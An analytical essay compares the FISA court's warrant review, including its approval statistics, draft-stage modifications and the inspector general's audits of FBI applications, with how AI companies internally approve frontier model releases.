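# What the record of surveillance warrant oversight implies for internal review of AI deployment decisions

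## How warrants and AI releases are approved

Warrant oversight requires someone outside an investigating agency to approve an intrusive search or wiretap before agents carry it out. In national-security cases, the reviewers usually work in secret and hear only from the agency seeking approval. In the United States, they are the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), which Congress created through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. The court approves nearly every request that reaches it in final form, and critics have long called it a rubber stamp.

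AI companies make a similar decision. Before a company releases a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, its staff test it for dangerous abilities and someone, usually at the company, decides whether to release it. Sceptics expect near-automatic approval here too. How far the warrant record supports this expectation depends partly on how similar the two procedures are.

### The path of a warrant request

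A typical request begins with an FBI agent who wants to monitor a suspected spy or terrorist. The agent supplies the facts and a Justice Department lawyer prepares the application. Under the U.S. Code, a federal officer must make the application in writing and under oath. The application must identify or describe the target, list the phones, accounts or places the government wants to monitor, and give the facts that led the government to believe the target is a foreign power or the agent of one. It must also describe the government's "minimization procedures", which limit what agencies may collect, keep and share about Americans.

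The application needs two senior approvals. The president's national security adviser, or another official the president designates, must certify that the information is foreign intelligence and that normal investigative techniques cannot reasonably obtain it. The Attorney General must find that the application meets the legal requirements. In 2024 Congress added a duty of candour. The application must include facts known to the applicant that might undercut it, and the applicant must certify that the government's lawyers know of anything that might reasonably call its accuracy into question. This duty is important because the judge has few other ways of learning such facts.

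The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether to approve each application. The Chief Justice picks its eleven members from among sitting federal district judges, who serve part-time for at most seven years and take turns on duty for a week. According to the court, the government must submit a draft application at least seven days before it seeks a ruling, except in emergencies. Court staff withhold the duty judge's name from the government until the close of business on the Friday before the judge's week begins, after the deadline for drafts has passed, so that the Justice Department cannot choose a sympathetic judge. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the statute, often questions the government about it orally, and writes the judge an analysis that points out any weaknesses.

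The judge reads both documents and signals the next step, which may be approval without a hearing, a demand for more facts, a hearing, conditions, or denial of all or part of the request. The government can then add information, narrow the request, postpone it or drop it. If it goes ahead, it then files the final application. The judge may still change the order, for instance by authorising a shorter period of surveillance than the government wanted. A judge who denies a final application must write down the reasons. Because most of the bargaining takes place over drafts, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress two sets of figures for 2025, one counting proposed applications and the other final ones.

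The legal test leaves the judge less freedom than the word "approval" implies. Under the U.S. Code, the judge "shall enter" an order, as requested or as modified, on making four findings:

1. A federal officer made the application and the Attorney General approved it.
2. The facts that the applicant submitted give probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that such a power or agent is using, or is about to use, the phone or account in question.
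3. The minimization procedures meet the statutory definition.
4. The application contains every required statement and certification.

For an American target, the judge also checks the senior official's certification, but may reject it only if it is "clearly erroneous". The test does not allow a judge to refuse because the surveillance seems unwise or a poor use of effort. Some of the court's high approval rate therefore comes from the statute, regardless of the judges' temperament.

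The target takes no part in this process, which lawyers call *ex parte*, or one-sided. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court says this is because notice would alert the target to the coming surveillance and because the applications contain classified information. Judges also hear requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps and search warrants without the suspect, for the first of these reasons. When the judge holds a hearing, the participants are the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application, a witness from the agency, the court's staff lawyer and people from the clerk's office. Certain congressional leaders have a right to attend. The judge can also appoint an amicus, an outside lawyer or technical expert who gives the court independent arguments or advice. But the court considers most individual applications unsuited to an amicus because they depend on the facts about one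 person and raise no new question of law or technology.

Under one large programme, Section 702 of FISA, the court reviewed the general procedures agencies used to choose foreigners abroad as targets, but did not rule on each target. Congress extended that authority only to 12 June 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026), and it then lapsed. In mid-November, Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the programme's supporters hoped to revive it through the annual defence bill. Individual warrants rest on other parts of FISA, which did not lapse.

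### The path of a model release

AI companies write their own release procedures, although California law now requires large developers to publish and follow theirs. The first such policy dates from September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to produce one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve policies contained thresholds of dangerous capability, and nine stated conditions for halting a deployment. Several companies have since replaced the versions that METR compared, but the newer ones follow the same broad sequence.

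That sequence ends in a release gate, where the company must decide whether a model meets set safety conditions before wider use. Staff first work out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe and set the level of ability at which it would. In Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, a model reaches the "high" level for weapons of mass destruction if it gives someone with, say, a science degree meaningful help in developing and delivering a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Testers then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, using extra tools and fine-tuning where these help. If the model reaches the threshold, engineers add safeguards such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring for abuse, limiting who may use it, and tightening security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a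 thief could copy). Staff then test again and judge how much risk remains. An internal group reviews the results and usually makes a recommendation to executives or a board, who decide.

OpenAI has a board committee that can halt a release. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are arguments about how much severe risk its models pose. Four other large developers have simpler formal arrangements.

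At Microsoft, staff send the test results and a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance. In the recommendation, staff argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy the model securely. The officers "or their delegates" make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find the limits of the model's abilities. Internal audit and the board oversee the process as part of ordinary corporate governance.

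On 8 April, Meta replaced its earlier policy with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (Meta, 2026). The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk make the main decisions under the new framework. They assign the model a risk level before any safeguards are applied. After reading the assessment of the remaining risk, either may ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve deployment. The Director works under the Chief AI Officer, and according to the section on accountability, deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. Employees can report breaches in confidence, but under a protocol Meta is still drafting, the reports would go to the internal governance function and the same two officers.

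It is harder to say who decides at Google DeepMind. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached a risk threshold goes to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For the highest thresholds, this body also receives a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. No person or committee is named in the framework's one-paragraph governance section. In its annual update on AI responsibility, Google (2026) identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. It is unclear from either document who sits on the forum or how its members vote.

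xAI (2026) undertakes to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but in its framework of 30 June it names nobody who makes that judgement. It does assign "risk owners", whose job is to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents. Six months earlier the company had at least committed itself to numbers. In its December framework xAI (2025) would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. The second bar was very low. Still, an outsider could have checked a release against either figure, and the June framework replaces both with an overall judgement of the evidence.

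The change at xAI points to a difference from the warrant process in who controls the test. Congress wrote the test that the FISA court applies, and neither the FBI nor the judges can amend it. An AI company writes and applies its own test, and can revise it between one model and the next. The company's test may also depend on what its competitors do. Google DeepMind considers whether a rival already offers a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. There is a case for this, since a release that adds little to what is already available adds little danger. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful company's safeguards become the standard for all of them.

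### Three arrangements

Comparisons between courts and company committees tend to run together three different ways of organising a review.

Self-review is review by people who belong to, or answer to, the organisation that wants the approval. The sign-off rules at Meta and Microsoft are clear examples, and nothing in the frameworks of Google DeepMind or xAI places the decision outside the company. Self-review can include some independence. At Microsoft, experts outside the model's development team decide whether to bring in external testers. But the final decision is still made by officers of a company that has spent heavily on the model and hopes to sell it.

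In one-sided outside review, someone the applicant does not employ makes the decision, but only the applicant presents a case. The FISA court normally works this way. Its staff lawyers look for weaknesses in a request on the judge's behalf, but they do not represent the target.

In two-sided outside review, an independent decision-maker also hears from an opponent, as in an ordinary trial. This happens rarely in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which cites two notable cases. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with surveillance directives, and the court ruled for the government after both sides filed arguments. In 2022 a recipient whose name is still secret challenged a directive under Section 702 and won a modification, which a higher court upheld the next year. In both cases the opponent was a party that had received a directive, and the people under surveillance were not heard.

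Much of the warrant process is also self-review. The agent, the Justice Department lawyer, the certifying official and the Attorney General all belong to the executive branch, and the court can approve a final application only if the official has certified it and the Attorney General has approved it. Most AI release committees correspond to this internal vetting. Approving nearly everything is therefore harder to defend for a company committee than for a court. The requests a court grants have already passed the government's own reviewers, while no outside body has to check for what the committee missed.

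The reasons for excluding the other side from warrant proceedings also don't fully apply to AI releases. A wiretap fails if the target learns of it, but a model release can succeed even if the public knows about it in advance. Companies do have secrets to protect, such as commercial methods and test results that might help someone build a weapon. The FISA court protects classified material by choosing its amici from a pool of people who have passed background checks, and a company could vet a critic in the same way.

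### Seven questions

The labels are too coarse to predict how a reviewer will behave. Two courts that hear only one side can still differ in what they read and whether anyone checks their work. Seven questions reveal these differences, though few cases are relevant to all seven.

1. **Who appoints and pays the reviewer?** The Justice Department can neither choose nor dismiss a FISA court judge. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk answers to the executive whose approval a release needs.
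2. **Can it refuse with effect?** Executives may overrule a committee that only advises, however independent its members are.
3. **Does anyone argue the other side?** A reviewer can ask hard questions alone, but an opponent has a reason to look for the ones that nobody has thought to ask.
4. **Does it see the underlying evidence?** A FISA court judge rules on a sworn account of what is in the FBI's files, and may ask for more. Microsoft's executives receive documentation and a recommendation from staff. Anyone who works from a summary will struggle to notice what its author left out.
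5. **Does anyone recheck what it approved?** An approval rate, high or low, cannot show whether the approved applications were accurate. For that, someone has to go back to the files.
6. **Are refusals and changes published?** The federal courts' administrative office counts the proposed applications that the FISA court modified or denied. Meta promises a public report on each frontier model it releases, which leaves out any model it decided to hold back.
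7. **Does every decision reach it?** Google DeepMind's framework requires sign-off on internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, only where the risk is high and the concern is automated AI research or a model acting against its developers' intentions. Where the concern is misuse, such as help with weapons, the requirement covers external deployment alone.

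## The US surveillance court's approval figures

Critics who call the FISA court a rubber stamp rely largely on its approval rate. Between 1979 and 2012, federal agencies made 33,900 requests to the court and its judges denied eleven, an approval rate of 99.97%. Clarke's 2014 essay *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* quotes scholars and journalists who took this rate as a sign that the court was not doing its job.

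For most of those years, outsiders knew the court's work mainly through a brief letter that the Attorney General sends every April. FISA has required such a report since 1978, according to *Trump's First Year Sees a Record Number of FISA Denials* (2018), an analysis by the foreign-policy think tank FPRI. Reno (1999), then Attorney General, covered 1998 in three sentences, reporting that the government had made 796 applications and that the court had issued orders in all of them without modifying any.

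EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table the privacy group compiled from these letters, lists zero rejections for every year before 2003. These figures leave out some resistance from the court. In 1997 a judge declined to approve an application as written but allowed the government to amend it. The government moved to withdraw the case instead, and the table still lists no rejections for that year.

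### Two counts of the same requests

In 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice filed 254 final applications for wiretaps or physical searches. The court approved electronic surveillance in all 250 applications that included a request for it, and modified eight of the orders. The federal courts' administrative office counted 257 proposed applications. Judges granted 157 of these as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so they changed or refused 100 (39%).

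Both counts are correct, but they include different requests. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts every application that the government signed and filed in final form, plus drafts that the government dropped after learning that the court would not grant them as written. Its 2025 total is three higher than the Justice Department's, and it lists three requests as denied in full. Those three were evidently drafts that never became final applications, so the Justice Department had no refusals to report.

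A partial denial drops out of the Justice Department's figures in much the same way. If the government wants to tap four phones and the judge finds probable cause for only three, the lawyers delete the fourth and file a final application for the rest, which the judge approves. The administrative office records a partial denial, while the Justice Department records an approval. If the judge will allow only 60 days of surveillance instead of 90, the government writes 60 into the order it files. The administrative office then records a modification, while the Justice Department records an approval without changes. At least 70 of the 82 modifications in 2025 must have happened at the draft stage, since the Justice Department reported only eight for electronic surveillance and filed only four other applications.

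The two counts differ on every application for business records, a much smaller group of requests. The government made three such applications in 2025. The Justice Department reported that the court approved all three without modification, while the administrative office reported that the court modified all three.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. For 2017, the Justice Department reported 1,349 final applications, with none denied and 154 (11%) modified, according to the national-security blog post *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (emptywheel, 2018). By the administrative office's figures, the court modified 26% of proposed applications that year. By 2025, the Justice Department's percentage had fallen to about 3% and the administrative office's had risen to 32%. Judges were intervening more, but at an earlier stage, so someone who read only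 the Justice Department's count would conclude that they were intervening less.

### The reporting duty of 2015

Congress required the second count in the USA FREEDOM Act, which it passed in June 2015, partly because of the scrutiny that followed Edward Snowden's leaks about secret surveillance programmes. Under the act, the director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must publish how many applications the court received under each surveillance power, and how many it granted, modified and denied. The web page for the office's *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* has a report for every year since.

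The Attorney General's older reporting duty, in the US Code's *Report of electronic surveillance* (2018), uses similar wording to call for the number of applications and the numbers granted, modified and denied. Refusals became visible mainly because the courts' office also began counting, and it treats a refused draft as an application, while the department that writes the drafts does not.

Judges had complained about the gap before Congress acted. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, pointed out in his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that the annual statistics covered only final applications, leaving out changes and withdrawals at the draft stage.

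The first report from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts covered only 8 June to 31 December 2015. The surveillance court denied five applications in that period, according to EPIC. The Justice Department counted 1,457 requests and no rejections for all of 2015, according to IVN's *FISA Court Rejected Zero Surveillance Requests from NSA, FBI in 2015* (2016), which relayed a Reuters story.

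The new method soon misled people. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had rejected a record number of applications in Donald Trump's first year as president. It compared the 26 full and 50 partial denials that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts listed for 2017 with a total of 21 for the previous four decades or so. But for almost all of those earlier years, the only figures were the Justice Department's, which left out refused drafts. As emptywheel objected, only the old measure went back that far, and by that measure the court had denied no applications in 2017.

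### Ten years of figures

The table gives the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' count of requests for wiretaps, physical searches or both. It starts with 2016 because that year's report was the first to separate partial denials from modifications. The last column adds modifications, partial denials and full denials.

| Year | Requests decided | Granted unchanged | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full | Changed or refused |
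|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,485 | 1,141 | 310 | 26 | 8 | 23% |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 | 353 | 47 | 24 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 830 | 245 | 40 | 27 | 27% |
| 2019 | 863 | 586 | 224 | 37 | 16 | 32% |
| 2020 | 489 | 334 | 121 | 22 | 12 | 32% |
| 2021 | 391 | 271 | 97 | 20 | 3 | 31% |
| 2022 | 324 | 221 | 80 | 16 | 7 | 32% |
| 2023 | 328 | 243 | 71 | 13 | 1 | 26% |
| 2024 | 307 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 | 26% |
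| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 | 39% |

News reports usually quote somewhat higher totals, 1,752 requests for 2016 and 352 for 2024, because they include requests under other powers, such as demands for business records and, where the number is public, the yearly certifications under Section 702. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts listed three such certifications for 2023, and the court modified all of them. The cover letter to the 2018 figures mistakenly gives the number of requests received, 1,318, as the number granted (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2019).

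Over the ten years, judges changed or refused 1,999 of 6,958 requests, or 29%. They refused 5% in full or in part. They denied 101 requests in full, about nine times the eleven denied in the court's first 33 years, although they received roughly a fifth as many requests. Most of this difference probably comes from counting dropped drafts. Nobody published the equivalent figure for the earlier period, so it is impossible to tell whether the judges' strictness also changed.

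The volume of requests fell by 83%. Intelligence officials linked the 2020 drop to the pandemic, which had changed their targets' behaviour, according to ClickOnDetroit's *US intel agencies sharply cut surveillance during pandemic* (2021). The pandemic can explain only part of the decline, because the 2019 total was already 42% below the 2016 level (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2020) and the numbers did not recover afterwards. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists general reasons why such statistics fluctuate: operational priorities, world events, technical capabilities, the behaviour of targets and changes in technology. It adds that agencies often cannot disclose which reasons apply. The list omits stricter review, which could also have discouraged some requests.

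The share of requests that judges changed or refused rose from 26% in 2024 to 39% in 2025. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise, since there were several hundred requests in each year. The judges may have become stricter, or the requests may have been drafted less well, but it is impossible to tell which from the counts alone.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a request as "modified" only if there are substantive changes to the government's proposed order, such as a shorter period of surveillance, a new duty to report back to the court, a corrected description of the target, or tighter rules on handling Americans' information. Some of these changes restrict the government only slightly. The office doesn't count changes to the application itself, so the published rate omits some important interventions. For example, if a judge doubts that there is probable cause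 and the government supplies more facts, the request still counts as granted unchanged.

The share of requests that the court leaves unchanged also depends on the type of request. From 2016 to 2024, the court left unchanged 94% of requests to target Americans abroad and 72% of requests for wiretaps and searches. The same judges and staff lawyers handled both types, so the difference probably doesn't mean that they reviewed the overseas requests less strictly. Either the government prepares those requests more carefully or the judges have less to correct in them.

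### What two judges counted

Two presiding judges have offered figures of their own in the court's defence, and neither matches the table exactly.

Walton reported that 24.4% of the matters submitted between July and September 2013 changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. The figure covered all types of request. It included changes to the information in an application as well as to the powers granted, so it was broader than the administrative office's later measure. Walton thought the quarter was typical but warned that the exchanges were mostly informal. It could take judgement to decide whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

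James Boasberg, who served on the court from 2014 to 2021, told a privacy conference in March 2026 that judges require changes to about 20% of applications before approving them (MLex, 2026). The figure excludes refusals, and he gave no dates for it. The nearest equivalent in the table is the share of wiretap and search requests that judges modified, which ranged from 21% to 26% between 2016 and 2024. Boasberg's figure is slightly low for those years and well below the 32% for 2025, which the Justice Department reported to Congress a month after the conference.

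Boasberg also gave examples of the questions judges ask, such as how the government knows that the target, and not the target's wife, will use a particular computer. A judge can find that kind of gap by reading the application carefully, but would find it much harder to notice a fact that the FBI has left out.

### Why applicants rarely lose

Clarke argues that the approval rate would be close to 100% even if the judges were demanding, because agencies have little reason to file requests they can predict will fail. An application takes time to prepare, and a government lawyer who loses is embarrassed in front of judges and staff the lawyer will meet again. The requests that reach the court are therefore not a random sample of the surveillance that agencies would like to conduct.

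In ordinary lawsuits, the two sides tend to settle when both can predict the result, so the disputes that reach a judgment are often uncertain ones. An agency that wants a wiretap has nobody to settle with. It can either apply or go without, so it applies in the cases it is confident of winning.

The argument holds only if the agency can make good predictions, and Clarke gives two reasons to think it can. The government had 33,900 earlier requests to learn from, and judges reveal their view of a draft before the government submits the final application. Government lawyers can then fix or abandon a doubtful request. Clarke reasons that without this early signal, the government might file many requests with an 80% or 90% chance of success and lose some of them.

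If this is right, other one-sided proceedings should have similar results. The closest comparison is wiretaps in ordinary criminal cases. State and federal agencies made 50,419 requests for these between 1968 and 2012, and courts approved 99.93%. Walton cites the period from 2008 to 2012, when five of 13,593 applications failed. Clarke also looked at warrants that let police search a property and tell the owner later. Judges approved 760 of 763 in the year to September 2008. Approval rates were lower, but still high, for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases in Connecticut (90%) and for requests to re-examine patents (92%).

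Clarke uses the comparison to argue against two rival explanations for the FISA court's approval rate. James Carr, a former judge on the court, had attributed the rate to the low standard of probable cause. But police who want to delay notice of a search must also show that the delay is necessary, and judges approve their requests almost as often. Other commentators pointed to the large number of FISA court judges first appointed to the bench by Republican presidents. The judges who hear criminal wiretap requests are politically more mixed, yet their approval rate is about the same. The narrow legal test may still matter indirectly, because it makes a judge's decision easier to predict.

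One weakness of the comparison, which Clarke accepts, is that the criminal courts might be rubber stamps too. They may also negotiate over applications out of public view, since Walton describes their handling of drafts as very similar to the surveillance court's. Another difficulty is that criminal wiretaps usually face a later test, because prosecutors want to use the recordings at trial, where the defendant can ask the judge to exclude them. A lawyer preparing a wiretap request therefore has a reason to be careful even if the judge who approves it is not. Foreign-intelligence surveillance faces this test far less often. According to ODNI, the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings in 2025 that it intended to use certain information obtained under FISA.

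Clarke predicted that the government would still win nearly every time even if reforms satisfied the court's critics, and that prediction has held up well. In 2015, Congress provided for outside lawyers in some of the court's cases, and ten years later the court still approved every final application for electronic surveillance.

### When a high approval rate is a good sign

Clarke's argument shows that a strong reviewer can have a very high approval rate. A weak reviewer can too, but the difference between them can be quantified. Suppose an agency gains 100 from each request that is approved and loses 5 for each request it prepares. Suppose also that one in five of the requests it would like to make is bad, meaning that the true facts do not justify it.

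If the reviewer catches 99% of bad requests, the expected benefit of filing one is only 1. That is less than the cost, so the agency files only sound requests and the reviewer refuses none. If the reviewer catches 5%, the expected benefit is 95, so the agency files everything and the reviewer refuses about 1% of requests. If the reviewer catches 80%, the expected benefit is 20, which still exceeds the cost. The agency keeps filing bad requests, and the reviewer refuses 16% of all requests, the highest rate of the three. In this example, a rising refusal rate could therefore mean that a weak reviewer has improved or that a strong one has got worse.

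The strong reviewer's good record also depends on the agency knowing which of its requests are bad. An FBI agent who believes a dishonest informant will not hold the request back, however strict the judge. Nor will an agent who knows of an awkward fact but expects the judge never to learn of it. Applicants have much more reason to remove flaws that a reviewer would find than flaws that a reviewer would miss, so the applications they select can read well and still be untrue.

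The draft figures rule out the crudest version of the rubber-stamp charge, that the court signed whatever it received, because it changed or refused 29% of requests over ten years. They also raise a difficulty for Clarke's account, because an applicant with more than four decades of experience should need fewer corrections by now. One explanation is that the government does not know which judge will be on duty when it submits a draft. Another is that the government has little reason not to ask for too much if the worst likely outcome is that the judge narrows the request. Some of the modifications would then reflect bargaining more than scrutiny.

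AI developers have even less reason to hold back. By the time a release committee meets, the company has already paid to train the model, and asking for approval adds little to that expense. A developer might still withhold a doubtful model to avoid the embarrassment or delay of a refusal, but only if refusal is a real possibility.

### What a refusal rate cannot show

The underlying problem is that one number has to stand in for several unknown ones. Let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *d* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of sound requests that the reviewer wrongly refuses. The refusal rate *r* is then:

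*r* = *b*·*d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*

Assume for simplicity that the reviewer never refuses a sound request, so that *f* is zero and *r* is just *b* times *d*. A refusal rate of 1% then fits many different situations, including these two:

| | Bad requests (*b*) | Share caught (*d*) | Refused, per 1,000 | Bad requests approved, per 1,000 | Share of approvals that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful applicant, perfect reviewer | 1% | 100% | 10 | 0 | 0% |
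| Careless applicant, weak reviewer | 20% | 5% | 10 | 190 | 19% |

Both reviewers refuse ten requests and approve 990, but 190 of the second reviewer's approvals are mistakes. An outsider who sees only the totals cannot tell the two reviewers apart.

The rate sets a minimum on the share of bad requests only if the reviewer never refuses sound ones. In that case (*f* = 0), at least 1% of the requests must have been bad, because the reviewer refused that many. Otherwise, all ten refusals could be errors. The rate sets no useful maximum in either case.

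A higher refusal rate leaves the same uncertainty. In 2025 the FISA court refused 18 of 257 requests in full or in part, or 7%. If every refusal was right, this could mean that 7% of requests were bad and the judges caught them all. It could also mean that 35% were bad and the judges caught a fifth of them, in which case about 30% of the approved requests should have been refused. The published figures give no reason to prefer either reading. Counting modified requests as well would raise the rate to 39%, but a judge who corrects many visible flaws may still miss hidden ones.

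The missing number has to come from the approved requests. Auditors could estimate the share of these that were bad by checking the files for a random sample. Together with the refusal rate, and still assuming that *f* is zero, this estimate would give both *b* and *d*. With a refusal rate of 1%, an audit that found no bad approvals would mean that the reviewer caught every bad request, while an audit that found that 19% of approvals were bad would mean that the reviewer caught about one bad request in twenty.

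The refusal rate is even less informative for an AI release committee, because a company releases only a handful of frontier models a year. Even if one model in five were unfit for release, there would be about an 11% chance that ten in a row were fit. A committee that judged all ten correctly would then have the same record as one that approved them without reading the test results.

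## The FBI's checks on its own applications and searches

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), its internal watchdog, has checked a small number of surveillance applications against the evidence behind them. It examined four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, and then 29 others. The FISA court had approved all 33.

The FBI also has to check its agents' searches of data it already holds. Until 2024, agents could search communications collected under Section 702 for most Americans without prior approval. They broke the rules for these searches on a large scale for years, and then violations fell quickly. The reasons for the fall bear on whether an organisation can learn to review itself.

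### A file for every fact

The FISA court relies on the government's assurance that the facts in an application are right. In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 counterterrorism applications. In April 2001 the FBI adopted the Woods procedures, named after the FBI lawyer who drafted them, to make applications "scrupulously accurate".

Under the procedures described in DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), the case agent assembles a "Woods file" with a document to support each factual claim in the application. The file also holds the results of database searches that show whether the target has faced a criminal investigation or worked as an FBI informant. If the application relies on an informant, the agent must ask the informant's handler to confirm its description of the informant's reliability. A supervisor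 then checks the file against the application and signs a form, and a manager at headquarters verifies any facts that need confirming there. To renew an order, the agent must recheck the old claims and support the new ones.

The procedures require only the agent and the supervisor to compare the whole text of the application with the file. The many other officials who approve it, and the judge, depend on their work.

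### The Carter Page applications

The FBI sought to monitor Page early in its investigation of links between Russia and the Trump campaign. In December 2019 the inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications, with some in each, according to the public radio station WRVO.

One of the failures concerned Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose reports the FBI used as evidence. Emptywheel's *The Two New Material Errors Are the News from the IG Report* (2021) quotes the inspector general's explanation that the FBI did not get approval from Steele's handling agent for its description of him, which overstated his credentials. The inspector general also criticised the FBI for not giving the court potentially exculpatory information from informants, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ watchdog finds 'significant lapse'*.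 The FBI's explanations were "unsatisfactory across the board", but the inspector general could not determine whether the cause was gross negligence or intentional misconduct. The Justice Department later ruled that at least some of the orders were invalid, and the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, agreed that illegal surveillance had occurred.

If the agents had followed the Woods procedures, they would probably have caught the mistake about Steele, because his handler would have had to confirm the description. The missing exculpatory information is harder to catch this way, because a Woods file only contains support for what is in the application. An agent can document every sentence and still leave out the most important fact.

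### The audits of 29 other applications

The inspector general then examined whether the Page case was an exception. Auditors picked 29 applications to monitor Americans that the court had approved in fiscal years 2015 through 2019. They chose the sample by judgement rather than at random, so its error rate cannot be generalized to all applications.

The auditors reported their first results in March 2020. The FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of the applications. In each of the other 25, the auditors found claims that appeared to be wrong or lacked adequate support. After reviewing the findings, the FBI and the Justice Department told the court about 209 errors, an average of about seven per application. The auditors also identified another 209 claims that the Woods files did not support, although the FBI later found the evidence elsewhere in its records.

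The missing files led the FBI to take an inventory. Of the more than 7,000 applications it had made between January 2015 and March 2020, at least 183 had a Woods file that was missing, destroyed or incomplete. That is less than 3%, but nobody can easily repeat the check on an application without a complete file.

The Justice Department considered only four of the 209 errors "material", meaning important enough to bear on the judge's decision. Two of the four had only just come to light, and emptywheel considered them the real news in the final audit. DOJ OIG did not judge materiality itself, so the most important number in the exercise came from the department that had submitted the faulty applications.

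The FBI accepted the audit's findings and said the corrective steps its director had ordered after the Page report would address them, WRVO reported. FBI and Justice Department officials also told the court that many of the errors were typos or similarly minor, according to press coverage that the Justice Department collected. That was fair by the department's own count, in which 205 of the 209 errors were not material.

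DOJ OIG thought this reply missed the point. The Woods procedures exist to catch errors of every size before an application reaches the court, and they had failed to catch hundreds. Supervisors were supposed to confirm every claim, but the files generally did not show how thoroughly they had done so. Some field staff played down the importance of the procedures even during the audit. DOJ OIG recommended treating every error as potentially serious, because even a minor one exposes a flaw in a process the court relies on.

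### What readers of a summary can miss

The audits give a rough estimate of the share of bad approvals, the unknown in the refusal-rate formula. The four material errors could have been in as few as one application or as many as four, which is 3% to 14% of the sample. The sample was small, so the true share could fall outside this range. It could also be lower because a material error does not always mean that the judge should have refused, or higher because the audits compared claims with files, which is a poor way to find facts that an agent left out.

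Each application had gone through several layers of approval inside the FBI and the Justice Department before a judge saw it. These layers gave little protection against factual errors because most reviewers were reading the same agent's account. Another senior official's approval would not have helped much, but one person with the file and enough time to read it could have found many of the errors, as the auditors eventually did.

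A careful reader of a summary can still notice weak reasoning or a request that goes further than the evidence, and the FISA court's changes to drafts suggest that its judges often do. The auditors also did not test whether judges would have caught the errors if they had received the files. But an AI release committee that works from a staff summary has the same weakness as the court. Microsoft's executives, for example, could ask someone outside the development team to compare a sample of the claims in each recommendation with the original test results.

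The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which became law on 20 April 2024, addressed some of these problems. Besides imposing the duty of candour, the act, according to ODNI, requires the government to identify and corroborate any information in an application that comes from political sources or the press. When the government asks to renew surveillance of an American, it must summarise the intelligence that the earlier orders produced, and the same judge must generally hear the request. A judge who learns that months of surveillance produced nothing useful has a reason to question the original suspicion. The act also requires disciplinary action, up to dismissal, against officials who intentionally mislead the court.

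It is hard to tell whether applications have become more accurate. The FBI's internal auditors completed two audits of the applications' accuracy and completeness, in March 2024 and February 2025, and have since begun an audit of the Woods procedures. DOJ OIG described this work in 2025 but gave no error rates that could be compared with the earlier results.

### Searching for Americans under Section 702

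Section 702 compelled communications companies to hand over the messages of the government's foreign targets. If an American emailed one of those targets, those emails entered the government's databases too. The FBI received data only on targets connected with its full national-security investigations, which were about 3% of all targets in 2025 (roughly 10,600 of 349,823).

FBI staff can search this data for a name, phone number or email address. The purpose of the search must be to find foreign intelligence, and the user must have specific facts suggesting that it will find some. The user must also design the search to avoid retrieving unrelated information. The FISA court reviews these rules every year but does not approve individual searches.

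For the first decade of the Section 702 programme, the FBI had few internal controls on its searches. Staff at the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Counterterrorism Center had to write down why they were searching for information about an American, but FBI staff did not. The FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. Users could also search for many names at once, in a "batch job", with a single justification. The main check came afterwards, when lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) reviewed some of the searches.

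NSD found few problems until about 2016, when the number of improper searches began to climb. Many resulted from what NSD called "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard, according to DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). In 2018 the FISA court ruled that the FBI's search rules, as its staff applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

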